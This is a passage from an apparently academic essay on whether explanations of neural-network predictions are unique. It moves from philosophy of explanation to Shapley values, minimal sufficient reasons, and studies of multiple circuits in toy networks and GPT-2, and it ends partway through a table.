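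A complete list of operations exists for every prediction a neural network makes. Under the stricter rule, that list would exclude the running tally of good and bad words, the sentiment unit and every circuit as explanations. Interpretability would have nothing left to find out, although nobody understands a network just by having the list. This seems a good reason to reject the rule, at least as a rule about what people should accept as an explanation.

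McIntyre makes a similar objection to Kim's original principle. He argues that we always explain an event under some description, and that if we accept only the lowest level, we may lose sight of what we wanted to explain. Kim does take this hard line in places, writing that everyday psychology and neuroscience compete to explain the same things and that "one of them has to go".

Whether two explanations compete depends largely on how we count explanations. Moore counts two explanations as different if they differ in meaning. Socrates could explain why he drank the poison without knowing anything about neurons, so his explanation is different from the neural one. Kim counts two explanations as the same if one reduces to the other. Sophie Gibb, in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, argues that Kim's exclusion principle is only as plausible as the counting rule it relies on. She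 finds both available defences of that rule implausible and suggests a much weaker principle. For a neural network, the number of explanations matters less than whether the higher-level description is true.

### Answers to different questions

Norwood Russell Hanson imagined how different experts would explain a death on the road. The physician would cite multiple haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and the town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, agrees with Lewis that these people pick out different factors because they have different interests. But he adds that in one sense we cannot combine their answers, because one expert holds fixed what another varies. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says that the accident need not have happened if the driver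 had been able to see. The mechanic takes the shrubs as given and says that it need not have happened if the brakes had been better.

The answers do not contradict each other. It can be true both that good brakes would have prevented the accident even with the shrubs there, and that a clear view would have prevented it even with bad brakes. We only have to consider each change separately.

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, from the same book, van Fraassen defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as a set of three things:

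Q = ⟨P_k, X, R⟩

P_k is the topic, the fact the question is about. X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the person is asking for. The answer "because A" implies that P_k and A are true, that the alternatives in X are false, and that A is relevant in the sense of R.

The wording of a why-question often leaves open which alternative is meant. If we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If we ask why he ate it rather than refusing, we want to know his motives. Lewis says he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because a university in Melbourne invited him. He also likes places with good philosophy, but that would have been part of the story wherever he had gone, so it does not explain why he chose Melbourne.

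Whether attention explains an output depends on what the output is contrasted with. In the invented film review example, the token scores were −5.0 for "waste", −3.0 for "time" and −4.6 for "was". Any set of attention weights on these three tokens gives an average score between −5.0 and −3.0, and so an output between 0.007 and 0.047. If someone asks why the network called the review negative rather than positive, the answer is that the hidden states and θ gave every token a strongly negative score. Attention to "waste" does not explain this, because the review would have come out negative with any other weights. But if someone asks why the output was 0.01 rather than 0.047, attention to "waste" helps to explain the difference, because the output would have been 0.047 with all the attention on "time".

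The main objection to van Fraassen, made by Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, is that if he puts no limits on what can count as relevant, anything can explain anything. If he does set limits, they argue, he has to accept that good explanations have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which he wants to avoid. The objection seems right for neural networks. People may choose which question to ask about a prediction, but their interest in the word "waste" does not make it affect the output.

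Philosophers still disagree about how much a theory of explanation should consider the audience. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that philosophers have been reluctant to use findings from psychology, including interventionists, who analyse causes in terms of what would happen if we changed something. Interventionists recommend causal information because it is useful, but leave the people who use it out of their account.

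### Five relations between two explanations

Each condition in Kim's principle suggests a way that two explanations of an event can both be true. They can be incomplete, they can answer different questions about the event, or one can depend on the other. If none of this applies, both may still be true because the event had two causes, each sufficient to produce it. Agustín Vicente includes this exception in his statement of the principle. Otherwise, the two explanations contradict each other.

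Two explanations can each describe part of what produced a result, as with the bald tyre and the icy road. In the film review, with weights of 0.8 on "waste" and 0.2 on "time", "waste" contributes −4.0 to the average of −4.6 and "time" contributes −0.6. An explanation that mentions only "waste" and one that mentions only "time" are both true, but the second leaves out most of the calculation and would be a poor choice for most purposes.

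Two explanations can also answer different questions that are worded the same way. Van Fraassen's example is "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" We can answer that the heart pumps it, or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. Similarly, we can explain why a language model continues a repeated sequence correctly by describing the attention heads that find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. We can also answer that the training text contained many repetitions, so copying reduced the model's errors. Evidence for the first answer is not evidence against the second.

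Explanations at different levels are compatible if the lower-level facts make the higher-level description true. A calculator shows 12 because it multiplied 3 by 4, and also because certain transistors switched on. But if it had looked up the answer in a stored table, the statement about multiplication would be false, even if the statement about transistors were accurate. Similarly, a recurrent network keeps a tally only if its internal states behave like a tally. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to check this in the networks themselves. We therefore cannot defend a higher-level explanation just by saying it belongs to a different level.

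Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has two separately sufficient causes, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. Similarly, two attention heads might each push the score far enough for the network to classify a review as negative. Removing either head alone would leave the verdict unchanged, which is a problem for tests that remove one component at a time. In such cases both explanations are true and independent, and each is complete in the modest sense, so Kim's principle would be false without Vicente's exception. But a second stone that would have hit the window only if the first had missed is a mere backup, and did not help to break it.

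Finally, two explanations can make contradictory claims about the same mechanism. One witness says that the driver pressed the brake pedal and the brakes failed, and another says that the driver never touched the pedal. Similarly, one researcher might claim that a network adds up good and bad words regardless of their order, and another that it reacts to "waste of time" as a phrase. Shuffling the words would leave the network's score unchanged if the first claim is true, and would probably change it if the second is. At most one claim can be right, and both may be wrong. This is the only one of the five relations in which we must give up an explanation.

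It can be hard to tell whether two explanations contradict each other, because the contradiction often depends on an unstated claim that each explanation is complete. For example, two different circuits for the same behaviour conflict only if each researcher claims to have found all the components that the model uses for it.

Explanations can also conflict even when every fact they cite is true. In an example that van Fraassen takes from Nancy Cartwright, a university admits a lower proportion of women than of men, and Janet is rejected. Someone might say she was rejected because she is a woman. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to departments with low admission rates. Janet applied to one of these, history. Once we know her department, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. Both facts about her are true, but the claim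 that the university rejected her for being a woman loses its support. Similarly, knowing that a review contains both "waste" and "15 minutes" doesn't tell us which of them changed the score.

### Whether "waste" and "was" can both be responsible

The words "waste" and "was" are both responsible for the film review's score if "responsible" means "contributed to it", because the hidden states at both words enter the average. Jain and Wallace hold that the two cannot both be responsible, but in this sense they can be parts of one explanation.

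The claim is also false if "responsible" means that attention to the word would have been enough, since both heatmaps lead to the same score. But the network used only one set of attention weights, so this differs from the case of two stones hitting the window. The other set wasn't a backup either, because nothing in the network would have produced it if the first had failed.

On another reading, the responsible word is the one that received more than half of the attention. Jain and Wallace's claim is then true, because only one word can. But the weights the network actually used show that this word is "waste", so the second heatmap is no reason to call the first misleading.

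Jain and Wallace need "responsible" to mean that the word settled the score, so that the score would have been different if the attention had gone elsewhere. Two words cannot each have settled the score in this sense, so the claim is true under this reading. But their shuffling test suggests that neither word settled the score in this review. That is a good objection to the heatmap, and it does not depend on anyone having found the weights that highlight "was".

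The objection applies only to the attention on "waste". Deleting the word itself would also change the hidden states around it, so the word could be responsible for the score even though the attention on it is not.

The answer also depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the network attending to other words. Van Fraassen gives the example of a fuse that leads to a barrel of gunpowder. One person says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another says there would be none, because she knows Tom is careful and would disconnect the fuse first. Each is right about the situation they have in mind. Similarly, Jain and Wallace change only the attention weights, while Wiegreffe and Pinter train a whole new network. Their results do not conflict, because "if the network had attended to other words" means something different in each case.

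## Formal definitions: minimal sufficient reasons and Shapley values

The argument about "waste" and "was" depended on the word "responsible", which can mean several things. Computer scientists have proposed exact definitions of explanation that avoid this ambiguity, but two of the best known differ on whether an explanation must be unique. Under the one from logic, a single prediction can have thousands of correct explanations, while under the one from game theory it has exactly one, once we have agreed how to treat missing inputs.

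A very small model is enough to compare them. Suppose a program checks a film review for three words. Let x_1 be 1 if the review contains "waste" and 0 if it doesn't, and let x_2 and x_3 record "boring" and "cinema" in the same way. The program outputs 1, for negative, by this rule:

f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 OR x_2

It outputs 1 if the review contains "waste", "boring" or both, and it ignores "cinema". We want to explain its output for a review with all three words, which is the input (1, 1, 1).

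### Minimal sufficient reasons

A set of inputs is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. If v is the actual input, the set S is sufficient when

f(x) = f(v) for every x that has x_i = v_i for all i in S

A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any of its members. Researchers also call these sets abductive explanations, as in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), or prime-implicant explanations, after the term in logic.

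The review has two minimal sufficient reasons, {x_1} and {x_2}, because either "waste" or "boring" alone guarantees a negative verdict. The set {x_1, x_2} is sufficient but not minimal. The set {x_3} is not sufficient, because a review with only "cinema" gets a 0.

The number of reasons can grow very quickly. If a program outputs 1 whenever at least 10 of 20 words appear, and a review contains all 20, then any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient reason, so this single prediction has 184,756 reasons. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) also warns that a decision can have a very large number of reasons.

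*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. In the example, x_1 and x_2 are relevant, x_3 is irrelevant, and no input is necessary. An input that never affects the model's output is always irrelevant, because removing it from a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient.

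However, a model may use an input that is irrelevant to a particular prediction. For example, a review that contains "waste" and "cinema" but not "boring" is the input (1, 0, 1). Its only minimal sufficient reason is {x_1}, so x_2 is irrelevant to this prediction, even though the program checks for "boring".

Under this definition, different explanations of a prediction can all be true. Giving {x_1} as a reason means claiming that "waste" was enough, which remains true if "boring" was enough too. We can also combine the reasons into a single answer. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) calls a formula from which all the sufficient reasons follow a "complete reason". In the example, it is "x_1 = 1 or x_2 = 1". There is only one complete reason, so whether the explanation is unique depends partly on whether we count the individual reasons or the formula that covers them.

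As with two attention heads that are each enough for a verdict, removing one input at a time does not show which inputs matter here. All three leave-one-out scores are 0, so the two words that the program checks look the same as the one it ignores. The verdict changes only if we delete both "waste" and "boring". Researchers call a minimal set of inputs whose change can alter the output a contrastive explanation, and here the only one is {x_1, x_2}. Each kind of set determines the other, because the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every contrastive explanation.

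Minimal sufficient reasons are much harder to use with real networks. For a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, a reason is a set of pixels that guarantees the output for every setting of the remaining pixels, including settings that produce images nobody would draw. The set may have to be large to meet this requirement. Finding a small one is also difficult. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that one version of the search for a smallest sufficient set in a neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

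### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members. To apply it to a prediction, we treat the inputs as the members and choose a value function v. For every set S of inputs, v(S) is the output we assign to the situation in which only the inputs in S are present. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

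where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins S. The first is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φ_i is what input i adds on average if the inputs arrive one at a time in random order.

For now, let an absent word count as 0, so v(S) is the output for a review that contains only the words in S. Whichever of "waste" and "boring" is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orderings, and "cinema" never adds anything, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

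These scores satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the value of any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if we add two value functions together or multiply one by a constant, the scores add or multiply in the same way.

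The uniqueness theorem states that no other scoring method satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines a proof that starts from simple value functions. The simple function for a group T gives a set the value 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives every input outside T a score of zero. Symmetry gives the members of T equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to 1, so each member gets 1/|T|. Every value function is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so linearity determines all other scores. In the example, v is the simple function for {x_1}, plus the one for {x_2}, minus the one for {x_1, x_2}. That gives x_1 a score of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

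A method that always adds the words in the order x_1, x_2, x_3 would satisfy the other three axioms but not symmetry, giving scores of 1, 0 and 0. Lundberg and Lee, whose 2017 tool SHAP made Shapley values popular in machine learning, used a different list of axioms and claimed that it made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, disproved this claim with a similar fixed ordering. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) has a corrected theorem that includes a symmetry condition.

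Giving each input a single score loses information. Suppose the program requires both words, so that f = x_1 AND x_2. The word that is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, and the Shapley values are again 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But the AND rule has only one minimal sufficient reason, {x_1, x_2}, so both words are necessary. Someone who sees only these Shapley values cannot tell whether one word would have been enough.

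### The choice of value function

The theorem guarantees one set of scores for each value function, but it doesn't determine which value function to use. We could average over both possible values of each absent word with equal weight, instead of setting absent words to 0. If we fix nothing, three of the four combinations of x_1 and x_2 give 1, so v of the empty set is 3/4. Fixing either word at 1 raises the average to 1. Whichever of the two is added first therefore contributes 1/4, and the Shapley values are 1/8, 1/8 and 0.

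Both results are correct. The scores of 1/2 divide up the difference in output between this review and one without any of the words, while the scores of 1/8 divide up the difference between this review's output and the average output over all combinations of the words. In van Fraassen's terms, the two calculations use different contrasts. If we instead compared the review with one that contains "boring", the output would be 1 in both cases and every score would be zero.

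Sundararajan and Najmi list many such variants in the literature and conclude that, because they give very different results, the original uniqueness result is meaningless as an argument for any one of them. They see some advantage in choosing the comparison case, or baseline. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, we can choose a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. They admit that sometimes no baseline is compelling.

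They also prove a new uniqueness theorem for Shapley values with a fixed baseline, which adds two axioms. The first requires that the scores not depend on units of measurement. The second, demand monotonicity, requires that if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that input's score. They show that if demand monotonicity is replaced with another axiom, proportionality, the only method that satisfies the axioms is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero.

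For the function (x_1 + x_2)³ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1), the output is 216. Baseline Shapley values attribute 170 of this to x_1 and 46 to x_2, while integrated gradients attribute 180 and 36. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own axioms, so anyone who wants a unique answer has to justify choosing one set of axioms over the other.

The scores also depend on which output we explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a model's probability p, its log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), and its yes-or-no decision. The most important input and the signs of the scores could differ between the three explanations.

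### Credit for an input the model ignores

"Cinema" has received zero in every calculation so far. This can change if we use data to fill in the absent words. In conditional averaging, v(S) is the average output over the cases in the data that match the actual input on every member of S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = v_S]

Suppose "waste" and "boring" each appear in half of the reviews, independently of each other, and "cinema" appears in exactly the same reviews as "waste". Any review that contains "cinema" then also contains "waste", so the program will call it negative. Whichever of the three words we add first raises the average from 3/4 to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/12, even though the program doesn't check for "cinema".

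This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v and not to f. Although the program does not use "cinema", v depends on it because the word carries information about "waste". Sundararajan and Najmi show that unused inputs get a Shapley value of zero if all inputs are statistically independent.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in a trained linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of each patient, using data on 442 patients. The model gave seven of the measurements a coefficient of zero. The baseline method assigned those seven scores of zero, but conditional averaging assigned them nonzero scores. They worry that an auditor looking at the conditional scores might wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature.

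Sparse data cause another problem. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only that patient. Whichever measurement is fixed first then gets all the credit, so averaging over every order gives all ten measurements equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gives body mass index and sex identical scores. Averaging over similar patients helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi could not say how similar the patients should be.

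The main argument for conditional averaging is that the alternatives run the model on unrealistic inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) points out that filling in absent values at random ignores the dependence between inputs and can create inconsistent combinations. In the example, the zero baseline requires a review with "waste" but without "cinema", which never occurs in the data. This is harmless with such a simple rule, but a trained network may behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data, and the scores would reflect that behaviour. Another proposal is to fill in absent values according to the causal relations between the inputs, but this requires knowing those relations. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* concludes that none of these options is generally better than the others.

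The choice should depend on the question. If we want to know whether the program relies on "cinema", conditional averaging is misleading, because changing x_3 never changes the output. If we want to know what someone who sees only part of a review could learn about the verdict, "cinema" should get credit because it is informative. An auditor might want both answers, because a lending model can ignore sex and still refuse women more often by using something correlated with sex. A conditional score could help to reveal this.

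### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values for a different reason, which applies even when the inputs are independent. With uniform averaging, the earlier review (1, 0, 1), which lacks "boring", has Shapley values of 3/8, −1/8 and 0. "Boring" is irrelevant to this prediction because "waste" alone determines it, but the absence of "boring" still gets a score of −1/8 because a review without it is less likely than average to be negative.

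An irrelevant input can even get the largest Shapley value. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a decision tree with four binary inputs that outputs 1 only if x_1 is 0 and exactly one of the other inputs is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0) it outputs 0, and the only minimal sufficient reason is {x_2, x_3, x_4}, so x_1 is irrelevant. Yet x_1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, and the other three have −0.120 each.

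They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary variables at each of the 16 possible inputs. The table gives the percentages, calculated from their counts, of functions that show each mismatch for at least one input and of all predictions affected.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
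| An irrelevant input has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant input has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The percentages of functions that Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise make the serious mismatches look more common than they are for a single prediction. Trained models are also not a random sample of these functions, so the percentages don't measure how often SHAP users are misled. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of inputs.

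Marques-Silva and Huang reject the reply that users should look at the sign of each score. In the decision tree, x_1 = 0 has a positive score because it makes an output of 1 possible, whereas the other inputs have negative scores because they push the output towards 0, so someone who looked at the signs would not give x_1 as a reason for the output of 0. They object that x_1 plays no role in either keeping or changing the prediction. A better answer, from their count, is that in 11.65% of the functions an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one that has the same sign.

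A defender of Shapley values could reply that they measure something different from relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that nobody needs to change an irrelevant input to change the prediction, since such inputs never appear in a minimal set of changes that alters the output. This is true, but it gives a defender who doubts that relevance is the right standard no new reason to accept it. These minimal sets are contrastive explanations, and an input is relevant, by definition, if it appears in one of them or, equivalently, in a minimal sufficient reason.

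*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a more difficult case for that defender. Its model has two binary inputs and outputs 1 whenever x_1 is 1. When x_1 is 0, it outputs 3/2 if x_2 is 1 and −1/2 if x_2 is 0. For the input (1, 1), x_1 alone guarantees the output. The average output over all inputs is 3/4. Fixing x_1 first raises the average to 1, a gain of 1/4. Fixing x_2 first raises it to 5/4, and then fixing x_1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. The Shapley value of x_1 is the average of that gain and loss, which is 0, while the irrelevant x_2 gets 1/4.

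All four axioms hold here. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to an input that never matters, but it also allows a score of zero for an input that sometimes matters. The example refutes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 claim that any effect an input has on the output will show up in these scores.

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) instead blame only the value function. They keep the Shapley formula but now favour a value function with v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An input then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores become 1 and 0 in the two-input model and 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 in the decision tree, and remain 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the original review. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining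 the answers to database queries, also discusses the criticism and suggests other measures based on Shapley values.

The new value function is all-or-nothing, so a set of words that makes a negative verdict 99% likely is worth no more than the empty set. Checking sufficiency is also too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP, the tool that implements the new scores, checks it only on a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1. The average score was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for the iris data. The comparison has no independent standard, so it can't be used to determine which ranking is better.

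Minimal sufficient reasons and ordinary Shapley values do not show how a network computes its function. Both depend only on the network's output for each input, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways get the same explanations. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP does depend on the calculation, because it assigns credit layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this dependence a fault. For the product x_1 · x_2 · x_3, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it starts with the last two. Ordinary Shapley values are 1/3 each in both cases. These equal values better describe how much each input matters to the product, but they do not show which multiplication the network did first.

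## Whether the mechanism inside a network can be identified uniquely

Researchers who study circuits can observe and change the values inside a network, as well as its inputs and outputs. Even so, this may not be enough to determine which algorithm the network runs.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this expectation on networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data and modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets the accepted criteria. They know of no work on circuits that explicitly states the assumption that explanations are unique, but they quote many papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one.

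### Two ways to search for an algorithm

An explanation in this sense consists of an algorithm and a mapping that locates each step of the algorithm in the network. Researchers can begin with either. In a circuit-first search, they look for a piece of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what each neuron in it computes. In an algorithm-first search, they write down an algorithm that could solve the task, then look for neurons that behave like its intermediate variables.

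Each search has its own criteria. A circuit has to reproduce the network's outputs, which we can measure by its circuit error:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs tested)

A perfect circuit has an error of 0. Its interpretation then has to be consistent. Suppose a mapping τ translates each neuron's activation into a 0 or a 1. We can run the network for one step and translate the result, or we can translate first and then apply the algorithm's logic gate. The mapping is consistent if both routes always lead to the same value:

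τ(network step(h)) = algorithm step(τ(h))

Here h stands for the activations of the neurons that feed into the next one.

The algorithm-first search uses a causal test. For example, XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes P = x_1 OR x_2 and Q = NOT (x_1 AND x_2), and outputs P AND Q. On the input (0, 1), P and Q are both 1, so the output is 1. If we force P to 0, its value on (0, 0), the output changes to 0. If a neuron stands for P, the network should also output 0 when we run it on (0, 1) and patch in that neuron's value from (0, 0).

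Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of such predictions that come true:

IIA = (1/M²) Σ_(b,s) 1[A(b, P from s) = N(b, neuron from s)]

M is the number of possible inputs, b is the input we run, and s is the input we copy from. A and N are the outputs of the algorithm and the network after the swap, and 1[…] equals 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 predictions for each variable.

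Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different mechanisms. The mechanisms can differ in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out. This definition deliberately excludes pairs of explanations that answer different questions.

### A small network with 45,543 interpretations

Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that made no mistakes. For each of these, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted the activations. They also tested two candidate algorithms by trying every group of neurons as a location for each variable.

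The search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total. Both algorithms also fitted the network, and 159 mappings had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, even after those covered by a broader mapping were discarded.

A second network of the same shape had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. For this network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for XOR that they could build from AND, OR and NOT within a depth of three. Four of the formulas had perfect mappings, 12 in total. The causal test therefore rejected 52 algorithms but did not identify a unique one.

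As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

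By contrast, networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate. The number declined significantly up to four gates and showed no clear change after that. This is somewhat encouraging for people who study language models, which learn many tasks with one set of parameters.

Training made less difference. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had more than one explanation.

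### How much the explanations really disagree

Many of these explanations differ less than the word "incompatible" suggests. Two of the four formulas that passed the causal test in the second network are:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

Both formulas map to the same pair of neurons. At each neuron, the value that counts as 1 in the first formula counts as 0 in the second, so they are the same calculation with the labels swapped.

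The circuit interpretations include similar cases. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in this network. In half of them, a certain neuron is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. In the rest, it is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0. The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1, so it roughly tracks how many inputs are 1. A cut-off of −0.003 separates the lowest level from the other two, which gives NAND, and a cut-off of 0.321 separates the highest from the other two, which gives NOR. The readings look contradictory because the search allowed only two values per neuron.

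The first two interpretations on the list differ only in the final gate. If p and q are the two neurons before the output, one interpretation has NOT p as the final gate and the other has q AND NOT p. These gates disagree only when p and q are both 0, which never happens in this circuit, so checking consistency on ordinary inputs cannot distinguish them. A researcher could force both neurons to 0 and see which gate is right.

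The differences in location are harder to dismiss. In the second network, two different first-layer neurons can each be identified as computing A OR B. Both claims could be true if the network computes it twice, but a researcher who called either neuron the only place where this happens would be wrong. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the criteria do not single out one description, but weaker evidence that the network has thousands of rival mechanisms.

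Toy networks may also be a special case. XOR has only four inputs, so an interpretation has very few facts to fit, whereas a language model has to handle many kinds of text. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Any perfect circuit through the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuits or at least 3,209. The argument is valid, but the last layers had only three neurons each, so the count still comes from a tiny network.

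### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Researchers can search a language model for counterexamples to uniqueness, even though nobody can enumerate all its circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early language model, mainly using a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a text like "Anna and Tom went to the market. Tom gave a pear to" and should continue with "Anna". It counts as correct if it gives "Anna" a higher probability than "Tom", so guessing would be right half the time.

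They looked for circuits that can do the task with every other connection set to zero, and called these circuits sheaves. They used an optimizer to select which connections, or edges, to keep. Its loss was lower for circuits that were accurate and small, and whose removal stopped the rest of the model from doing the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges.

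The first circuit, A, had 1,158 edges and the second, B, had 1,289, each less than 4% of the network's edges. Both were 100% accurate. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the actual overlap is about twice that, though still very small. On the other benchmarks, which cover grammar and code, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

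They give a mathematical reason to expect this. If the output is roughly a sum of separate contributions from the edges, there are so many possible subsets of edges that some very different ones must have almost the same sum. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference between their sums does not change the answer. Alternative attention weights exist for much the same reason.

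Chen and colleagues also conclude that all the circuits are active when the model runs normally and that none is a mere backup. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. When they removed circuit A, the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet its accuracy was 46.2%, no better than guessing. If A and B were like the two stones that hit the window, each sufficient by itself, the model should still manage the task without A. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the remaining 30,000 or so edges interfere with B unless they are switched off. B is enough for the task when everything else is set to zero, which is much weaker than being enough whatever the rest of the network does.

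Chen and colleagues then asked whether the circuits at least have a common core. The circuits from twenty searches with the penalty had only 11 edges in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. They take this as evidence against a core, but if each search had picked about 3% of the edges at random, we would not expect even one edge to appear in all twenty. With everything except those 11 edges set to zero, the model also got over 90% of the answers right.

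Three of the 11 edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one late-layer attention head to the output. When the search was not allowed to use these three edges, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is strange because removing one edge already breaks the path.

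When Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names, they found small, accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three core edges. So there seemed to be a single essential mechanism partly because two kinds of sentence were treated as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes the standard workflow for averaging over all the examples and returning one circuit without checking whether the model handles all the examples in the same way.

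### Different circuits that do the same thing

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also behave differently. They studied how language models continue a repeated sequence, and varied only how common the words were. They used five versions of Pythia, a model family built for research, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they extracted circuits for four bands of word frequency and for a mixture of all four, three times each, which gave 75 circuits in total.

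Circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. This looks like evidence that the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms. To test this, the researchers started with the edges that appear under all five conditions, added those that appear under only one, and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others.

| Parameters | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Gain in accuracy, same condition | Gain in accuracy, other conditions |
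|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
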